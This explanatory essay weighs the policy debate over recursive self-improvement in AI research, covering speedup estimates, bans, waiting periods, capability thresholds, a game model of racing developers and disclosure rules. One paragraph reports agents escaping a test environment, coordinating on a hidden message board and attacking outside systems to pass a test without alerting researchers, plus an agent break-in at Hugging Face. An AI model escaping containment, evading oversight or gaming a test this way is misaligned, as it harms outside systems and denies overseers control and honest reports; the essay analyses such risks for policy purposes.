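The fear that one developer will gain a decisive lead also depends on speed. Suppose the leading company automates its research three months before its rival does. If automation makes research ten times as fast, in those three months the leader makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, while the rival makes three months' worth, so the lead grows from three months to 30. If automation only doubles the speed, the lead grows to six months. A 30-month lead might be enough to overpower everyone else, but a six-month lead probably isn't.

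Repeated self-improvement also poses a danger that doesn't depend on speed. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* mentions an AI company's warning that flaws in a model's goals could compound from one generation to the next. If each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that nobody notices and that its successors inherit, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations is about 40%, whether those generations take ten months or ten years. Slower self-improvement reduces this risk only if people use the extra time to inspect each model more carefully.

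Misuse requires no self-improvement. Yoshua Bengio listed it first among three global threats in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, followed by the concentration of power and the loss of control over AI. Luuk's model of how AI affects the world distinguishes intelligence from know-how and from control, meaning the actions an AI is able and permitted to take. In this model, an AI with ready-made instructions and the right access needs little intelligence to do great damage. Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems may do and keeping dangerous knowledge from them, however capable they are. In his simulations of digital work, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow authorisation.

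Unlike Luuk's simulated agents, real ones may not always wait for permission. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The National Law Review, which doesn't name the developer, describes more than 1,200 agents that escaped from a test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems, all to pass a test they expected to fail. None alerted a researcher, and the developer noticed only after one of the targets began tracking the attack. These agents had not designed better versions of themselves. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

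People could also lose influence gradually. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to grant bail to someone an opaque AI system has labelled "high-risk". The judge still has the final say but may hardly ever overrule the system. If officials, managers and voters come to rely on AI in this way, humans could lose control of most important decisions without any sudden jump in AI's abilities.

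These examples support part of Noah Smith's view that ordinary progress in AI may matter enough without an intelligence explosion. In his introduction to Naam's essay, Smith writes that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly so in most or all of them. If he is right, most of the dangers above will arrive with or without an explosion. The date still matters, because godlike AI in 2040 rather than 2027 would leave 13 more years to prepare, enough time for a government to pass many laws.

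### A yes-or-no question or a measurement?

Smith also writes that we will just have to wait and see whether the singularity arrives. This is a poor basis for policy because it gives no reason to act before the event happens, though it is a natural answer to a yes-or-no question about something nobody can observe in advance.

Asking only whether recursive self-improvement has begun can also produce a true answer that reassures people too much. BOL News reports that OpenAI says fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, but acknowledges that AI already speeds up parts of its research. Answering "no" would leave out how much faster research has become, which METR estimated at about a factor of two for Anthropic.

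A numerical estimate of the speedup is more useful for planning. In his response to METR, which KSL carried, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the rate at which AI progress accelerates "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". With an estimate, a regulator can ask whether its inspectors could keep up with a twofold speedup or a fourfold one.

Asking for a measurement also influences the conclusion. It focuses attention on whatever is easiest to measure, and a twofold speedup may sound manageable when what matters is whether it will be fourfold a year later. Measuring the speedup also doesn't show what faster research will produce. At an event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to start recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity to stopping AI from sending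 out space probes and taking over most of the universe. He thinks they varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a better version of today's AI, others an AI that runs its own factories, and others one whose ideas people couldn't understand at all. Two people could agree that research will go five times as fast and still disagree about which of these outcomes will follow.

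### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion must supply strong evidence for it. Bengio told the Security Council that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. Conitzer similarly argues that nobody can claim self-improvement is safe while its risks are so poorly understood.

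While the evidence is weak, what to do depends largely on which of these rules applies. Companies may continue if proponents have to prove that an explosion is coming, but must stop if the companies have to prove that it isn't, or that it would be safe. However, Thorstad's rule concerns what to believe and Bengio's concerns what to permit, so you can consistently think that an explosion is unlikely and still want a company to show that its research is safe.

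People can also decide whether to take a precaution without settling who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as costly as a precaution that would cut its risk by a tenth. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of the catastrophe is above 1%, so someone who puts that chance at 2% should favour it, as should someone who puts it at 25%. Someone who puts it at 0.1%, as the median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project did for human extinction, should reject the precaution unless the catastrophe would be more than 10,000 times as costly.

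This calculation assumes that the precaution does no harm beyond its cost. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, arguing that drastic policies designed for superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose typical harms include inequality. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that rules introduced too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting for mature research on the risks could take decades.

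### Banning autonomous self-improvement

In September 2026, Bengio called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. According to BOL News, he argued that AI should not independently develop more capable successors if this could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. Later that month, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute made a broader demand in the full title of *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), which calls for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. By November, Bengio wanted companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

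The usual objection to a ban is that governments couldn't enforce it, because they would have to monitor training runs and computing centres all over the world. A ban would also be easy to evade, because a company could have a person approve each step even if that person no longer understood the steps and approved whatever the AI recommended.

A ban on full autonomy would also do little to slow most of today's acceleration. Anthropic reports that AI performs none of its research fully autonomously, yet METR thinks the company has doubled its pace largely because of AI. The ban would therefore restrict companies very little until they came close to automating the whole research process. That makes it easier to accept, but it wouldn't address the concerns of people who think research is already moving too fast.

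### Slowing the pace

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing down instead of stopping. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, his two reasons were that self-improvement was "starting to happen" and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved in ways their developers didn't intend. The second reason would still support slowing down even if the self-improvement loop faded.

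Dario Amodei wanted every leading AI company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needs to pace itself, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

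A second essay, on 30 November, added a speed limit on self-improvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continue.

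A waiting period has an attractive property that a ban lacks, because it costs little if the skeptics are right. The older model can keep working during the wait, so the company loses only the extra speed that the new one would have provided. Suppose a company works at twice its old pace. The table shows what it would lose in a 90-day wait, with progress measured in months at the old pace:

| Pace with the new model | Progress without the wait | Progress with the wait | Loss |
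|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 6.6 months | 6 months | 9% |
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 10 times | 30 months | 6 months | 80% |

A 90-day wait also means a company can start using new models in its research only about four times a year. In Ord's models, a minimum time between generations is enough to keep growth finite. But growth could still be very fast, because a company could make each generation a bigger step. It could also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none "much more capable" than the last, so each model would have to be compared with those from several months earlier.

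Many critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan, but writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company could easily game the required risk reports if it wanted to. He also thinks the companies have given evaluators less access than promised.

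Others suspect the motives behind calls for a slowdown or fear its consequences. When Anthropic called in June for the option to pause AI development, the Economist article in Hindustan Times suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it judged the company's leaders sincere. In September, Donald Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Amodei himself insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

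#### Would anyone slow down alone?

Conitzer models the race as a game between two developers, who can each start recursive self-improvement or refrain. Starting it gives a developer a benefit of 1 but does expected damage d to both. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2d. If only one starts, it gets 1 − d and the other gets −d. If neither starts, both get 0.

The damage might not add up. Perhaps self-improvement always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Two attempts would then be no riskier than one, and each developer would get 1 − d if both started. The outcome depends on d and on which of these assumptions is right:

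| Expected damage d | If the damage adds up | If two attempts are no riskier than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| Between ½ and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Each starts only if it expects the other to |

When d is ¾ and the damage adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each gets −½ instead of the 0 they would get if both refrained. A promise to refrain would do little, because each would gain by breaking it, so they need an agreement with penalties.

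If d is above 1 and the damage isn't additive, neither developer wants to start first. Conitzer compares them to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well too, but both would prefer that nobody did. Outside evaluators who can confirm that the other developer is holding back may then be enough to keep both from starting. Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two assumptions. The model leaves out that a company and its government may disagree about d.

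### Thresholds and laws

Karnofsky recommends if-then commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its AI reaches a certain level of ability. He accepts that early versions will be vague and poorly justified, but argues that companies should adopt them anyway and keep improving them. This approach suits the dispute about self-improvement because people can agree on the safeguards even if they disagree about whether AI will ever reach the level that triggers them.

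A company's own threshold is weak mainly because the company sets it, measures whether its models have crossed it, and bears the consequences if they have. METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. Amodei's November essay suggests that a qualified agency should set capability thresholds and block the training or release of models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. According to Diario TI, the essay doesn't propose values for those thresholds.

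Anthropic's lobbying has been less strict about self-improvement than its chief executive's essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei said governments should be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk in any of four areas, which Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October covers only the first three, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

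Under that draft, the government could intervene only against an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for an order, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains. Mother Jones objects that the threshold is very high. The threshold fits self-improvement especially badly, because faster research doesn't injure anyone by itself, and by the time someone could show that harm was imminent, the dangerous models would already exist.

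The SAFE AI Act would regulate speed more directly. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes it as a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The act would also place government evaluators inside the companies. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher. If progress were twice as fast as before, those 18 months would bring what used to take three years. A skeptic could object instead that the act would let officials hold back a useful technology because of an acceleration that may fade on its own. Officials would also need a more precise measure of capability growth than the public data on Anthropic have allowed.

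### Preparing instead of slowing down

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm from AI, whatever its source. More secure software, for example, protects people both from criminals who use AI and from AI agents that escape their developers' control. It remains useful even if self-improvement fades, so work on it can start before the dispute about takeoff is settled. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as an important policy goal.

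Resilience takes time to build, though, and a fast takeoff would leave little time. Defenders may be able to use the same AI as attackers, but hospitals and power companies can't replace their equipment as quickly as an AI company can train a new model. Conitzer would also find improved cybersecurity unsatisfying as a condition for starting self-improvement. It might contain a stronger version of today's AI, but nobody knows how to prepare for an AI whose actions people can't understand.

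### What could both sides accept?

People who agree on little else support disclosure by AI companies. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, by Benton (2026), warns that superintelligence could make the pace of AI progress uncontrollable. Benton wants companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement and report safety incidents and near misses, according to Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). The newsletter Hyperdimensional opposes heavy regulation, yet its 2025 proposal *Be It Enacted* would require leading developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce serious risks, while leaving the development of the technology unregulated.

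Adding the speedup of research to such a law would be a small change. Anthropic has already published the share of its research that AI leads, and Fortune reports that the company encouraged competitors to release similar figures. Agreeing on what each side gets in return may be harder. *Be It Enacted* would also stop states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. A skeptic might find that reasonable, but someone who expects a takeoff by 2028 would be giving up those state laws during the only years they think matter.

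Both sides also have reasons to want outside evaluators. Proponents worry that a company could begin an intelligence explosion in secret, and skeptics suspect that companies exaggerate to impress investors. An evaluator with access to internal data could detect either problem. To be convincing, evaluators would need the right to publish their main figures even when a company objects, except for details that would help competitors copy its methods.

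The two sides could agree on a rule before they agree on a forecast. A skeptic who expects the speedup to level off at two or three would give up little by accepting a 90-day waiting period that starts only when the speedup reaches five. The rule would have to allow for measurement error. With the same relative uncertainty as METR's estimate for Anthropic, a measured speedup of five could mean a true speedup anywhere from about 3.3 to 7.5. A company near the limit would have an incentive to favor the lower figure, so someone outside the company would have to do the measuring.
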